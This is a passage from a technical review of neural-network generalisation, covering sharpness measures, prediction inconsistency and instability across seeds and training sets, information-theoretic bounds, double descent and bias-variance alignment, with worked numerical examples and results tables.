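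The learning rate also limits sharpness differently in Muon than in other optimisers. With Adam, the curvature, adjusted for how Adam scales its steps, tends to hover near a stability threshold during training. Čović and colleagues found that Muon remained stable well above the corresponding threshold, so there is no reason to expect the two optimisers to reach comparable sharpness, even at the same learning rate.

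### Combining sharpness with complexity

Neyshabur and colleagues argued in 2017 that sharpness predicts generalisation only when combined with a measure of the network's size or complexity. The combined scores in the 2019 survey offered modest support for this. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suspected that the problem was combining the two into one number with a fixed formula.

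They instead kept only pairs in which one network was both flatter and less complex than the other, and counted how often that network had the *larger* generalisation gap. Guessing would make this contradiction rate about 50%. They tried 16 combinations of a sharpness measure and a complexity measure, and compared tiny changes to the weights with large ones. In the large changes, the random noise added to each weight had a standard deviation of half that weight's size.

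The rates below use the average-case version of sharpness. The function norm is the overall size of a network's class scores on a fixed set of inputs, after subtracting each input's average score. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's values using the current mini-batch.

| Networks | Complexity measure | Contradictions, tiny changes | Contradictions, large changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 without batch normalisation | Weight norm | 49.5% | 3.4% |
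| VGG-13 without batch normalisation | Weight norm | 61.0% | 3.0% |
| Four architectures pooled | Weight norm | 65.6% | 29.9% |
| Four architectures pooled | Function norm | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| WideResNet without batch normalisation | Function norm | 27.7% | 31.3% |

The size of the changes mattered much more than the choice between average and worst-case sharpness. When combined with the weight norm, curvature at the solution was nearly useless for some networks, but large changes gave good rankings for the same networks. With the function norm, the rankings remained good even when Cheng and colleagues pooled architectures and datasets. None of the 16 combinations worked well for the WideResNet without batch normalisation, and Cheng and colleagues do not explain why.

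Confidence may again explain the advantage of large changes. For the one-weight cross-entropy loss $\log(1+e^{-w})$, curvature relative to the size of the weight, $w^2p(1-p)$, falls from 0.42 at $w=2$ to 0.0045 at $w=10$. A random change with a standard deviation of half the weight raises the loss by about 0.06 on average in both cases. A change this large occasionally reverses the classifier's decision, which greatly increases the loss if the network is confident.

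The results are less impressive as predictions of the error rate, because Cheng and colleagues define the gap by the loss. Suppose two networks in a two-class problem classify all their training examples correctly and get the same 10% of test examples wrong. If the scores for the two classes always differ by 2, the gap in cross-entropy is 0.2. If they always differ by 10, it is 1.0. The function norm ranks these networks correctly by loss, although they make the same mistakes. The contradiction rate also leaves out every pair in which one network is flatter but more complex, so a rate of 3% does not mean that sharpness and complexity can rank 97% of all pairs.

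### Larger training sets

Comparisons between networks trained on different amounts of data contradict the flat-minimum hypothesis. More data nearly always improves generalisation, but Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, found that it leads to minima with less volume. They estimated the volume by moving from the trained weights in 500 random directions, scaled to the size of each layer's weights, until the training loss reached 0.1. If $r$ is the distance travelled in one direction and $N$ is the number of weights, the volume is proportional to the average of $r^N$ over those directions.

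To separate the effect of the solution from the effect of the data, they measured the volumes of different minima on the same small training set. On 60 handwritten digits, the minimum found by training on only those digits had a much larger volume than the one found by training on all 60,000. Both networks fitted the 60 digits, but test accuracy was about 67.5% for the network trained on 60 digits and about 97.7% for the one trained on 60,000. The minimum with the larger volume also had the lower test accuracy on CIFAR-10, and this pattern persisted when they used SGD, SAM, convolutional networks or a stricter loss threshold.

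They suggest that training tends to find whichever kind of solution takes up the most volume. With 60 training digits, poor solutions take up far more volume than good ones. More data rules out the poor solutions by raising their loss, which leaves the good solutions as the largest, though they are still small in absolute terms. Measured on each network's own training set, the largest distance $r$ shrank roughly as $n^{-0.18}$ on the handwritten digits and $n^{-0.34}$ on CIFAR-10, where $n$ is the number of training examples. For the digits, ten times as much data reduced the distance by about 35%, which in a network with 235,000 weights shrinks the volume by a factor of about $10^{43{,}000}$.

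Dziugaite and colleagues found in 2020 that most of their measures correctly predicted the benefit of more data, which seems to contradict this. Many of those measures come from bounds that divide by the number of examples, $n$. The main term in the PAC-Bayes bound is proportional to $\|w\|/(\sigma\sqrt n)$, where $\sigma$ is the amount of noise that the weights tolerate. If $\sigma/\|w\|$ shrinks at the same rate as $r$, ten times as much data still reduces this term by about half for the digits and by 30% for CIFAR-10. Dividing by $\sqrt n$ therefore makes the bound correctly predict lower error with more data, even though the minima become less flat.

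When the training set was fixed, flatter minima again tended to generalise better. Small batches and SAM both produced minima with more volume and better test accuracy, though the link was noisy between seeds. Adding wrongly labelled examples to the training set shrank the volume faster than adding correctly labelled ones, which suggests that most sharp minima generalise poorly even though the best ones are sharp too. The usual effect of dataset size sometimes reversed on a task with two interleaved spirals and on modular arithmetic, where networks trained on more data had the larger volume, but the differences between dataset sizes on these tasks were no bigger than those between seeds.

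The results on the arithmetic task also conflicted with the evidence from grokking. Han and colleagues found that their sharpness measure dropped around the time a network began to generalise. Fan and colleagues found that the volume shrank steadily throughout training, including the long period before test accuracy improved, so by their measure the network was becoming sharper. Han and colleagues measured only the last layer of a transformer, whereas Fan and colleagues changed all the weights of a network with one hidden layer. Whether generalisation coincides with a flatter or a sharper solution can depend on the network and on which weights are measured, even for the same kind of task.

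## A direct comparison of prediction variability with sharpness

Large surveys have often compared sharpness with the generalisation gap, but few have also measured how much the same networks' predictions vary. Johnson and Zhang did so in 2023 and also proved a bound on the gap that depends on this variability. Their experiments are the most direct comparison of the two ideas, but the variability they compared with sharpness came from the seed, not the training sample.

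### Inconsistency and instability

Let $f_w(x)$ be the class probabilities that a network with weights $w$ gives for input $x$. Let $\bar f_S(x)$ be the average of these probabilities over seeds after training on the set $S$. Inconsistency and instability are

$$K_{\text{seed}}=\mathbb{E}_S\,\mathbb{E}_{w,w'\mid S}\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_w(x)\,\|\,f_{w'}(x)\big)$$

$$K_{\text{set}}=\mathbb{E}_{S,S'}\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\bar f_S(x)\,\|\,\bar f_{S'}(x)\big)$$

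where $w$ and $w'$ come from two independent runs on the same training set, and $S$ and $S'$ are independent training sets.

Suppose two seeds give a picture probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 for "cat" after training on one set, and 0.6 and 0.4 after training on another. The divergence between seeds, averaged over both directions, is 0.135 for the first set and 0.081 for the second. The inconsistency is the mean of these two values, 0.108. Averaging the probabilities over seeds gives 0.8 for the first set and 0.5 for the second, and the instability is the divergence between these averages, 0.208. When the differences are small, the sum of the two measures is approximately the expected divergence between two networks that differ in both training set and seed.

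### The bound on the generalisation gap

The theorem applies to a loss between 0 and 1 that changes by at most $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\sum_c|p_c-q_c|$ when the predicted probabilities change from $p$ to $q$. One such loss is the total probability that the network gives to the wrong classes, for which $\gamma=1$. Then, for every $\lambda>0$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{test}}-L_{\text{train}}\big]\le\gamma^2\lambda\,\psi(\lambda)\,\big(K_{\text{seed}}+K_{\text{set}}\big)+\frac{I(w;S)}{\lambda n},\qquad\psi(\lambda)=\frac{e^\lambda-\lambda-1}{\lambda^2}$$

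The third quantity, $I(w;S)$, is the mutual information between the trained weights and the training set. It is zero if the weights do not depend on the data and grows as the weights contain more information about which examples the network was trained on.

The proof has three main steps:

1. Let $\bar f$ be the average output over all training sets and seeds. It does not depend on any particular training set, so its expected training and test losses are equal. The gap must therefore come from the difference between the network's loss and the loss of $\bar f$.
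2. On fresh data, the mean square of that difference is at most $\gamma^2(K_{\text{seed}}+K_{\text{set}})$. This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which guarantees that two sets of probabilities are close when the divergence between them is small.
3. The difference can still be much lower on the training examples than on fresh ones, but only if the weights are tailored to those examples. The mutual information limits how much tailoring is possible.

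We can choose the $\lambda$ that gives the smallest bound. When $I(w;S)$ is small compared with $n$ times the variability, the result is about

$$\gamma\sqrt{\frac{2\,(K_{\text{seed}}+K_{\text{set}})\,I(w;S)}{n}}$$

*Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (Xu and Raginsky, 2017) gives an earlier bound that depends on the mutual information but not on the variability. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound is $\sqrt{I(w;S)/2n}$, which is 0.071 for 50,000 training examples and a mutual information of 500 nats (about 720 bits). With the same sample size and mutual information, and $\gamma=1$, Johnson and Zhang's bound is 0.048 if the inconsistency and instability add up to 0.1, and 0.025 if they add up to 0.025.

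The theorem does not cover ordinary cross-entropy, which can grow without limit, or the error rate, which can jump when a probability changes slightly. It is also only an upper bound, so it does not imply that high variability causes a large gap, and evidence for that has to come from experiments.

### The term that cannot be measured well

To calculate the mutual information for a network with a million weights, we would have to estimate a probability distribution in a million dimensions from a small number of training runs. Johnson and Zhang therefore measured inconsistency and instability but not the mutual information. Their experiments test whether variability alone predicts the generalisation gap, which the theorem does not guarantee.

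The third term also makes the bound loose when training is deterministic. Suppose training outputs the mean of 1,000 numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1, plus random noise with standard deviation $\tau$. The mutual information is

$$\tfrac12\ln\Big(1+\frac{0.001}{\tau^2}\Big)$$

The mutual information is 0.37 nats for $\tau=0.03$, 3.5 for $\tau=0.001$ and 10.4 for $\tau=0.000001$. It becomes infinite when we remove the noise, although the prediction hardly changes and generalises just as well. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) uses the mean as an example of this problem. Storing weights with finite precision keeps the mutual information finite, but the limit is far too high to be useful. A million 32-bit weights can hold up to 22 million nats, or about 440 for each of 50,000 training examples.

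Fixing the seed also doesn't necessarily reduce the other terms. In the earlier temperature example, fixing either seed raises the variance across training sets from 2.67 to 4.67, which equals the total variance. Inconsistency falls to zero, but the instability of the resulting deterministic procedure can rise by the same amount.

Other researchers have changed the information term to avoid the problem. The conditional version in the 2020 paper measures how well the output reveals which example from each of several known pairs was in the training set. An algorithm that reveals one training example then has only one bit of information, even if its ordinary mutual information is infinite. *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms* (2021) measures the information in a network's predictions, which is much easier to estimate than the information in its weights.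 It also covers deterministic training by adding noise to the predictions. The resulting bound depends on how stable the learned function is, so it also links variability to generalisation. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) presents the same work again.

### Different training sets and learning rates

In their first experiment, Johnson and Zhang measured inconsistency and instability. They drew four disjoint training sets from each of three image datasets, with 4,000 examples per set for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 120,000 per set for ImageNet. They trained with eight seeds on each CIFAR set and four on each ImageNet set, so each training procedure required 32 networks for each CIFAR dataset and 16 for ImageNet.

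The sum of inconsistency and instability followed the generalisation gap closely when the weights were averaged over the later part of training, and also when the learning rate decayed to zero. With a constant learning rate and no averaging, the sum followed the gap only among runs with the same learning rate. Higher rates increased inconsistency but left instability almost unchanged, so networks trained at different rates could have similar gaps but very different sums.

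SGD noise can explain this, because at a constant learning rate it leaves two runs at different points around a solution. For a weight with curvature 1, raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.2 roughly doubles the variance of its final position. That increases inconsistency, but averaging over seeds removes most of the scatter, so instability hardly changes. The scatter also doesn't necessarily change the generalisation gap, because it can raise the training loss as much as the test loss. Averaging the weights or lowering the learning rate removes most of the scatter and leaves differences that are more relevant to generalisation.

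The theorem allows for the same pattern. Noisier final weights carry less information about the training set, so the mutual information may fall while inconsistency rises. We cannot tell how much the two effects offset each other without measuring the mutual information.

This experiment is the better evidence about training-set variance because it used separate training sets. But the CIFAR sets were less than a tenth of the usual size, and the results might differ for networks trained on all 50,000 images. Averaging over eight seeds also leaves some seed variance in the estimate of instability. For small differences, this raises the estimate by about an eighth of the inconsistency, or a quarter with the four seeds used on ImageNet.

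### Inconsistency against sharpness

Johnson and Zhang compared prediction variability with sharpness on ten combinations of dataset and network. They trained each network in four ways: standard training, training that encourages consistency, SAM (which searches for flat solutions), and consistency training combined with SAM.

Consistency training trains two networks together from different random starting points. Each network minimises its usual loss plus a penalty for differences between the two networks' outputs on unlabelled inputs. This is a form of co-distillation, in which networks learn from each other's predictions.

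For each combination, they tested how well a single measure could predict the generalisation gap of a network left out of the fit. The table gives the lowest and highest prediction errors across the ten combinations.

| Measure | Lowest error | Highest error |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Sharpness as a rise in loss near the solution | 0.21 | 0.98 |
| Largest eigenvalue of the Hessian | 0.50 | 1.00 |

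Inconsistency was the more dependable predictor. Its highest error was only slightly above the lowest error for the rise in loss, the better sharpness measure, and well below the lowest for the Hessian eigenvalue. The rise in loss predicted the gap fairly well for some combinations and very badly for others.

In some cases, however, sharpness did better when Johnson and Zhang measured it on labelled held-out data. This version partly measures the network's mistakes. A network that has fitted its training set has small gradients on those examples, but it can have large gradients on held-out examples that it gets wrong, so a small change in the weights causes a larger rise in the held-out loss. The result suggests that part of inconsistency's advantage comes from using fresh inputs, which the usual sharpness measures do not. It does not make sharpness more useful in practice, because anyone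 with labelled held-out data can measure the generalisation gap directly.

In Mason-Williams and colleagues' 2025 experiments on CIFAR-10, disagreement between seeds ranked the training conditions correctly and sharpness did not, which supports the main result. Their results on TinyImageNet show that disagreement between seeds is not always the better predictor.

### How far the comparison supports training-set variance

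The comparison with sharpness used networks trained on one training set with different seeds, so it measured inconsistency but not instability. It therefore gives only indirect support to the idea that training-set variance predicts generalisation. The two kinds of variance do not always change together, since inconsistency rose in the learning-rate experiment while instability barely changed. A direct test would train networks on several independently sampled training sets under each of the four methods and compare instability with sharpness across the same networks.

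There were also few models in each combination, and repeating a training method with new seeds may add little information. Balsubramani (2026), in *Exact information accounting for SGD methods*, trained a ResNet-20 from 20 seeds under one setting. The generalisation gap barely differed between these runs and was uncorrelated with sharpness, although sharpness tracked the gap across batch sizes on two networks. If seeds make equally little difference in Johnson and Zhang's experiment, most of the evidence in each combination comes from the differences between the four training methods. An irrelevant measure has a 1 in 24 chance of ranking four methods correctly. Success in all ten combinations is very unlikely to be luck, but it could reflect some other consistent effect of the training methods.

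Consistency training could confound the comparison, because it directly reduces inconsistency and also gives the network extra unlabelled data. If the extra data improve generalisation other than by reducing inconsistency, inconsistency and the generalisation gap will fall together even if neither affects the other. Keskar and colleagues' comparison of batch sizes had a similar weakness.

Johnson and Zhang found that reducing inconsistency during training improved performance. There is reason to expect this under squared error, because seed variance is part of the test error. Averaging the predictions of two independently trained networks halves that variance, and two networks that learn from each other may gain some of the same benefit. But the generalisation gap need not shrink along with the test error, since averaging can lower the training loss too.

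Stronger measures of curvature might also have narrowed the difference. In Shoham and colleagues' 2025 tests, the soft rank correlated strongly with the gap, while the largest eigenvalue had almost no correlation with it. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) introduces a measure that adds up mini-batch sharpness over several training steps. Across 1,152 models with different architectures, optimisers and settings, this measure correlated with the gap more strongly than the standard sharpness measures. Johnson and Zhang's results therefore favour inconsistency over two common measures of sharpness, but not necessarily over every curvature-based measure.

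### Estimating inconsistency from one network

Training many networks to measure inconsistency is expensive. Kim, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Inconsistency-Aware Minimization*, propose a substitute that requires only one network and unlabelled inputs. Their *local inconsistency* is the largest change in the network's predictions that a small change in its weights can cause:

$$Q_\rho(w)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_w(x)\,\|\,f_{w+\delta}(x)\big)\approx\tfrac12\rho^2\lambda_{\max}(F)$$

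where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. They estimate it by repeatedly moving the weights in the direction that most increases the divergence and then rescaling the change to length $\rho$.

The link to Johnson and Zhang's measure depends on the strong assumption that different seeds scatter the final weights around one solution, with the same small variance $s^2$ in every direction. Inconsistency would then be about $s^2\,\mathrm{tr}(F)$, whereas local inconsistency depends on the largest eigenvalue of $F$. Even if a few eigenvalues dominate the trace, as they often do in trained classifiers, Kim and colleagues' approximate limits allow a tenfold difference on a ten-class problem. In practice, different seeds can also lead to distant solutions, which a search near one network cannot find.

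They tested the measure on CIFAR-10 with two kinds of network, each trained under various settings. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation with the generalisation gap.

| Network | Local inconsistency | Trace of the Hessian | Largest Hessian eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer convolutional network | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Wide residual network | 0.37 | −0.04 | −0.12 |

On the smaller network, local inconsistency had no advantage over the two Hessian measures. The wide residual network's runs differed in augmentation and weight decay. There, both Hessian measures correlated positively with the generalisation gap within groups of similarly trained networks but not across all the networks, whereas local inconsistency correlated moderately with the gap across all of them.

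The choice of inputs may matter more here than whether the measure uses predictions or loss. When a network fits its training data almost perfectly, $F$ and the Hessian are nearly equal on those data, so local inconsistency measured on them would be nearly the same as ordinary sharpness. Kim and colleagues measured local inconsistency on separate, unlabelled images. A network trained without augmentation can be very confident on its training images, which lowers its measured sharpness, but much less confident on new ones. This could explain why the Hessian measures failed across augmentation settings while local inconsistency did not.

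Kim and colleagues also used local inconsistency as a training penalty. In ordinary supervised training on CIFAR-10, test error was 3.68% with SGD, 3.31% with SAM and 3.28% with the penalty, but an adaptive version of SAM did better, at 3.15%. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the error was 22.66% with SGD, 21.80% with SAM and 21.36% with the penalty.

The penalty helped much more when it was also calculated on unlabelled images. With only 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, the test error was 22.45% with SGD and 19.95% with SAM, both using only those images. Adding the penalty reduced the error to 15.07%. Its advantage over SAM was therefore about 5 points, compared with 0.03 points in ordinary training on the same dataset. This strengthens the concern that extra unlabelled data accounted for some of the success of Johnson and Zhang's consistency training.

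### Language models

Studies of language models have measured seed variance in similar ways, but have rarely compared it with the generalisation gap. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared five seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, using the openly released Pythia models. It measured the expected divergence between two seeds' predictions for the next token (a word or part of a word), which is essentially inconsistency.

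The models became more alike between about step 16 and step 256, while they were learning how common each token is. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, as they began to use context, even though their prediction loss kept falling. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again. The smallest models ended training about as far apart as they started, despite predicting far better.

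Inconsistency is therefore a poor guide to whether a language model is improving during training. Untrained models all give nearly equal probabilities to every token, so they agree closely but predict badly. Fehlauer and colleagues did not measure the generalisation gap, so their results do not contradict Johnson and Zhang's claim about it. The gap may have been small throughout training, because language models see most of their pretraining text only once or twice.

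Differences between seeds can still reveal unusual training runs. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compares the final predictions of Pythia models with 410 million weights. The predictions from two seeds differed from the rest much more than the rest differed from one another. Both runs had sudden loss spikes during training and were outliers in performance. Fehlauer and colleagues included one of them, seed 3, among their five runs at this size. It may have inflated the divergence they measured, but it does not explain the same pattern in the smaller models.

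Fine-tuning continues a language model's training on a specific task, often with repeated passes over a small dataset, so overfitting is a greater concern. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports that, on two standard collections of language tests, both overall scores and predictions on individual examples vary significantly with the fine-tuning seed.

The pretraining seed also affects the results of fine-tuning. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compares 278 models pretrained on synthetic data with different seeds. Their pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, but their generalisation after fine-tuning differed by a factor of up to 7.2.

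Further experiments in the same paper tested whether a weak seed improves by learning from a strong one. During fine-tuning, the researchers trained weak Pythia models to imitate the internal representations of strong models that differed only in pretraining seed. The test required combining two facts learned separately. At the larger of the two model sizes, imitating a strong model's later layers raised one weak model's score from 0.278 to between 0.47 and 0.56, and another's from 0.370 to between 0.48 and 0.55. A control with similar regularisation but no strong model to imitate usually did worse.

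These results support co-distillation as a practical method, but they do not show that lower variability caused the improvement in generalisation. Making strong models imitate weak ones would also bring their predictions closer together, but it could make the strong models worse. The test data also differed in kind from the training data, so the experiment did not measure the ordinary generalisation gap.

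## When training-set variance follows test error and when it does not

Johnson and Zhang compared sharpness with seed variance, but other researchers have measured how predictions change with the training sample, mostly to find out why large networks generalise well. Under squared error, test error is the sum of label noise, squared bias and variance. Variance therefore follows test error when squared bias stays roughly constant or changes in the same direction. If squared bias falls faster than variance rises, test error falls.

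### Estimating the variance from one dataset

Most researchers have only one dataset, so they make several training sets from it. In *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020) split the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images into random halves and trained a network on each. Half the squared difference between the two networks' predictions on an input is an unbiased estimate of the variance at that input. If one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.7, the estimate is 0.02. They averaged these estimates over the test images and over three random splits, so they trained six networks at each width. When they checked the method on two separate parts of the data, the variance estimates differed by only 3%.

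However, the estimate describes networks trained on 25,000 images, and it is usually too high for a network trained on all 50,000. For the mean of $n$ numbers, halving $n$ doubles the variance. The estimate can also be too low, as the table shows for linear regression with normally distributed inputs and label noise of variance 1. Where several settings of the weights fit perfectly, the regression uses the smallest one. The table gives the variance of the predictions due to label noise.

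| Weights | 1,000 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.43 | 1.51 |
| 900 | 9.09 | 1.25 |

Using a half-size training set overstates the variance by a factor of 3.5 with 300 weights, but understates it by a factor of seven with 900. The 900-weight model is extremely sensitive to noise on the full training set because it has nearly as many weights as examples, and removing half the examples means the two numbers are no longer close. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) similarly warns that the variance of test scores between runs can spike at some training-set sizes instead of falling smoothly.

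The bootstrap keeps the training set at full size by drawing $n$ examples with replacement. Neal and colleagues used 50 such samples at each width. A bootstrap sample of 50,000 images contains only about 31,600 different ones, and any two samples share many of them. For an ordinary mean, the repeats compensate for this, and the bootstrap estimates the variance correctly. If a method averages only the distinct examples, the bootstrap gives about 58% of the true variance. Networks that fit every image perfectly may be closer to this kind of method, since an extra copy of an image changes them little.

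Neither of these designs averages over seeds, so both include seed variance, which leftover noise from a constant learning rate can inflate. Separating seed variance from training-set variance, as Neal and colleagues also did, requires training even more networks, and even small experiments can require a lot of compute. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (Cheng and Spiegel, 2026) used about 145 H100 hours for 496 runs of a five-layer network, all on CIFAR-10 and without varying the training sample. Estimating test error requires only one run and a labelled test set.

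### Wider networks and double descent

Statisticians long expected larger models to have less bias but more variance, so that test error would first fall and then rise with size. Geman and colleagues claimed in 1992 that neural networks follow this pattern. In 2018, Neal and colleagues pointed out that Geman's network experiments did not support the claim, and repeated the measurement on networks with one hidden layer. Both bias and variance fell as they widened the networks, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The same happened with only 100 MNIST images, as long as they tuned the learning rate for each width.

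On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, however, the part of the variance due to the seed fell with width once the networks were large enough, while the part due to the training sample rose slowly and then levelled off. The fall in total variance therefore came from the seed, and training-set variance in the strict sense did not follow test error. This matters for comparing networks of different widths using Johnson and Zhang's instability.

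Yang and colleagues used a 34-layer residual network and a range of widths from an eighth of the standard width to four times it. The bias fell steadily, while the variance rose and then fell. They saw the same pattern with other architectures, datasets and losses, and noted that it was already visible in Neal and colleagues' graphs. The shape of the test error then depends on how large the variance is relative to the bias, as these invented numbers show:

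| Width | Squared bias | Small variance | Test error | Large variance | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

Test error falls at every step with the small variance, even though the variance quadruples between widths 1 and 4. When the variance is five times as large, test error falls, rises and falls again, a pattern called *double descent*. In Yang and colleagues' main experiment, the variance was small compared with the bias and test error fell steadily. Replacing some training labels with random ones raised the variance and produced double descent.

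Variance and test error also usually moved in opposite directions as residual networks got deeper. Deeper networks had slightly higher variance but lower bias, and their test error was usually lower.

Yang and colleagues also calculated the curves for a simplified network whose first layer is random and frozen. Suppose that it has $d$ inputs and $p\le d$ hidden units, all without non-linearities, that the labels are free of noise and depend linearly on the inputs, and that there are far more examples than inputs. With $\gamma=p/d$ and almost no weight decay,

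$$\text{squared bias}=(1-\gamma)^2,\qquad\text{variance}=\gamma(1-\gamma),\qquad\text{test error}=1-\gamma$$

The hidden units give the network $p$ random directions out of $d$, and it can learn only the part of the true function that lies in them, which is a share $\gamma$ on average. As $\gamma$ rises from 0 to ½, the variance rises from 0 to 0.25 while the test error falls from 1 to 0.5. In this limit, every training set leads to the same function once we fix the first layer, so all of the variance comes from the seed. The calculation explains why seed variance rises and falls, but not how variance from the training set alone behaves.

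Recent work broadly supports this account of double descent. The textbook-style *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes the phenomenon largely to variance. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) measured variance using five disjoint CIFAR subsets of 10,000 images each, with 20 runs at each width, and found that it peaks slightly below the width at which the networks fit all their data. The steady fall in bias does not occur in every setting. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) analyses a simplified version of the diffusion models used in many image generators. In one setting, bias falls throughout as model size increases, while in another it falls and then rises.

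Cheng and Spiegel found that the peak in test error comes from variance that depends on the random seed. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels replaced at random. Single networks made more test errors at width 10 than at width 8, on the way up to the peak. When they averaged the predictions of 32 or more seeds, the wider network made fewer errors and the peak disappeared. Averaging over seeds does not remove the variance due to the training sample alone, so that variance cannot have caused the peak. Adlam and Pennington had calculated that the peak comes from the interaction between seed and sample, which averaging over seeds also removes.

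### A constant predictor and a lookup table

Variance can fail badly as an indicator of test error. A constant predictor, for example, has zero variance however often it is wrong. Its training error is as high as its test error, so its zero variance still correctly indicates the lack of a gap between the two.

The other predictor is a lookup table. It returns the stored label for any input in its training set and zero for every other input. If the labels are 1 and −1, and 50,000 training inputs are drawn from a pool of 50 million, a fresh input is in the table with probability 0.001. The variance at that input is 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.001, while the squared error is 0 on the training set and 0.999 on fresh inputs. The table therefore has a large test error, a large gap and almost no variance. Nikolaou's look-up classifier also has a large gap, but it uses a sensible vote for unfamiliar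 inputs, so it has little excess error. Johnson and Zhang's bound still holds for the table because storing the training set makes the mutual information very large.

Real networks resemble the constant predictor when they underfit. Yang and colleagues' narrowest networks had low variance and high bias, as untrained language models do. Underfitting is easy to detect because the training loss is also high. Low variance is therefore informative only when the training loss is also low.

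Deep networks seldom behave like lookup tables, although a low training loss does not rule this out. The closest case is a network trained on purely random labels, which it can only memorise. If it returned a neutral answer for fresh images, it would give each of the ten classes a probability of 10%, for a cross-entropy of 2.30. Near the peak, Cheng and Spiegel's networks had an average cross-entropy of 8.66 on fresh images with random labels, which means they were confidently wrong. Averaging the probabilities from several seeds lowered this loss, which can only happen if the seeds give different predictions. Retraining such a network and comparing the predictions would therefore reveal that it had memorised its data.

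The resemblance may grow with size, however. Wider networks trained on random labels had a lower loss than those at the peak, so their predictions for fresh images may have been closer to neutral. The resemblance is almost complete in Arpit's linear regression with 100 times as many weights as examples, because each example affects the prediction almost only at its own input. We cannot tell from variance at fresh inputs alone how close the largest deep networks come to this, which depends on how much they share between inputs.

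### Bias and variance on individual examples

If bias and variance were always equal, test error could be calculated from variance alone, apart from label noise. Chen, Lukasik and colleagues (2023), in *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off*, trained twenty 50-layer networks on bootstrap samples of ImageNet, each from new initial weights, and calculated the bias and variance for each test image. Squared bias roughly equalled variance for images that the networks classified correctly. On a logarithmic scale, bias accounted for 97.7% to 99.6% of the variation in variance across four combinations of network and dataset.

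Those percentages make the relationship look stronger than it is, because easy and hard images differ in variance by orders of magnitude and a logarithmic scale makes the remaining scatter look small. On a linear scale, the scatter widens as the bias grows, so variance is least informative about the hardest images. For images that the networks got wrong, which we can identify only with labels, the squared bias was usually larger than the variance. For example, if all the networks give the same wrong class a probability of 100%, the squared bias summed over classes is 2 and the variance is 0.

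Chen and colleagues explain the alignment partly by calibration, extending Jiang and colleagues' argument about disagreement. Suppose every network is completely confident, and 90% of them vote for class 1 on some set of inputs. The variance is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 at each input. If the votes are calibrated, 90% of the inputs belong to class 1 and have a squared bias of 2 × 0.1² = 0.02. The other 10% belong to class 2 and have a squared bias of 2 × 0.9² = 1.62. The average squared bias is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.18, which equals the variance. This equality holds only when we average over both the inputs that the majority gets right and those it gets wrong, so calibration alone does not explain why Chen and colleagues saw the alignment among correctly classified images. Their second argument uses the geometry of the last layer in fully trained classifiers and assumes a particular form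 of noise in the features.

Bias and variance can also align across images without aligning across networks. When Chen and colleagues averaged over all test images and compared residual networks of different sizes, they found the same pattern as Yang and colleagues: as networks grew, bias fell steadily while variance rose and then fell. The smallest networks showed no alignment even across images. Variance is therefore more useful for identifying the images on which a large network has high error than for choosing a network size.

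Noisy labels also weaken the alignment. Chen and colleagues measure bias relative to the label given to each image, so a wrong label creates bias even when every network predicts the true class.

### Unstable predictions with stable accuracy

Retraining a network with a new seed usually changes its test accuracy. Jordan showed in 2023 that most of this change can come from the limited size of the test set, so the size of the change may not be a reliable measure of variance. He trained a nine-layer residual network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed. After 64 epochs, average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points.

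To see whether the lucky runs were really better, he divided the 10,000 test images into two halves. The quarter of the runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. Jordan also calculated how much accuracy would vary if a network's mistakes on different images were independent. If a share $\varepsilon_i$ of the networks gets image $i$ wrong, the variance of the test error would be

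$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

This gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, which accounts for almost all of the observed 0.149. The small excess implies that accuracy on the underlying distribution has a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. The figure for ImageNet was similar, at 0.034. Accuracy on the underlying distribution varies this little only when training runs for long enough. After 4 epochs, its standard deviation was 0.52 points, compared with 0.56 on the test set.

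The networks' predictions varied a great deal from run to run. Jordan shows one test image that 36% of the networks classified correctly and another that 61% did. Each run gets a different set of images wrong, but about the same number of them. Seed variance in the predictions is therefore informative about the training procedure's average error but not about which run is best, since the runs are all nearly equally good. Looking for a correlation with test error across seeds of one procedure mostly means trying to predict noise in the test set.

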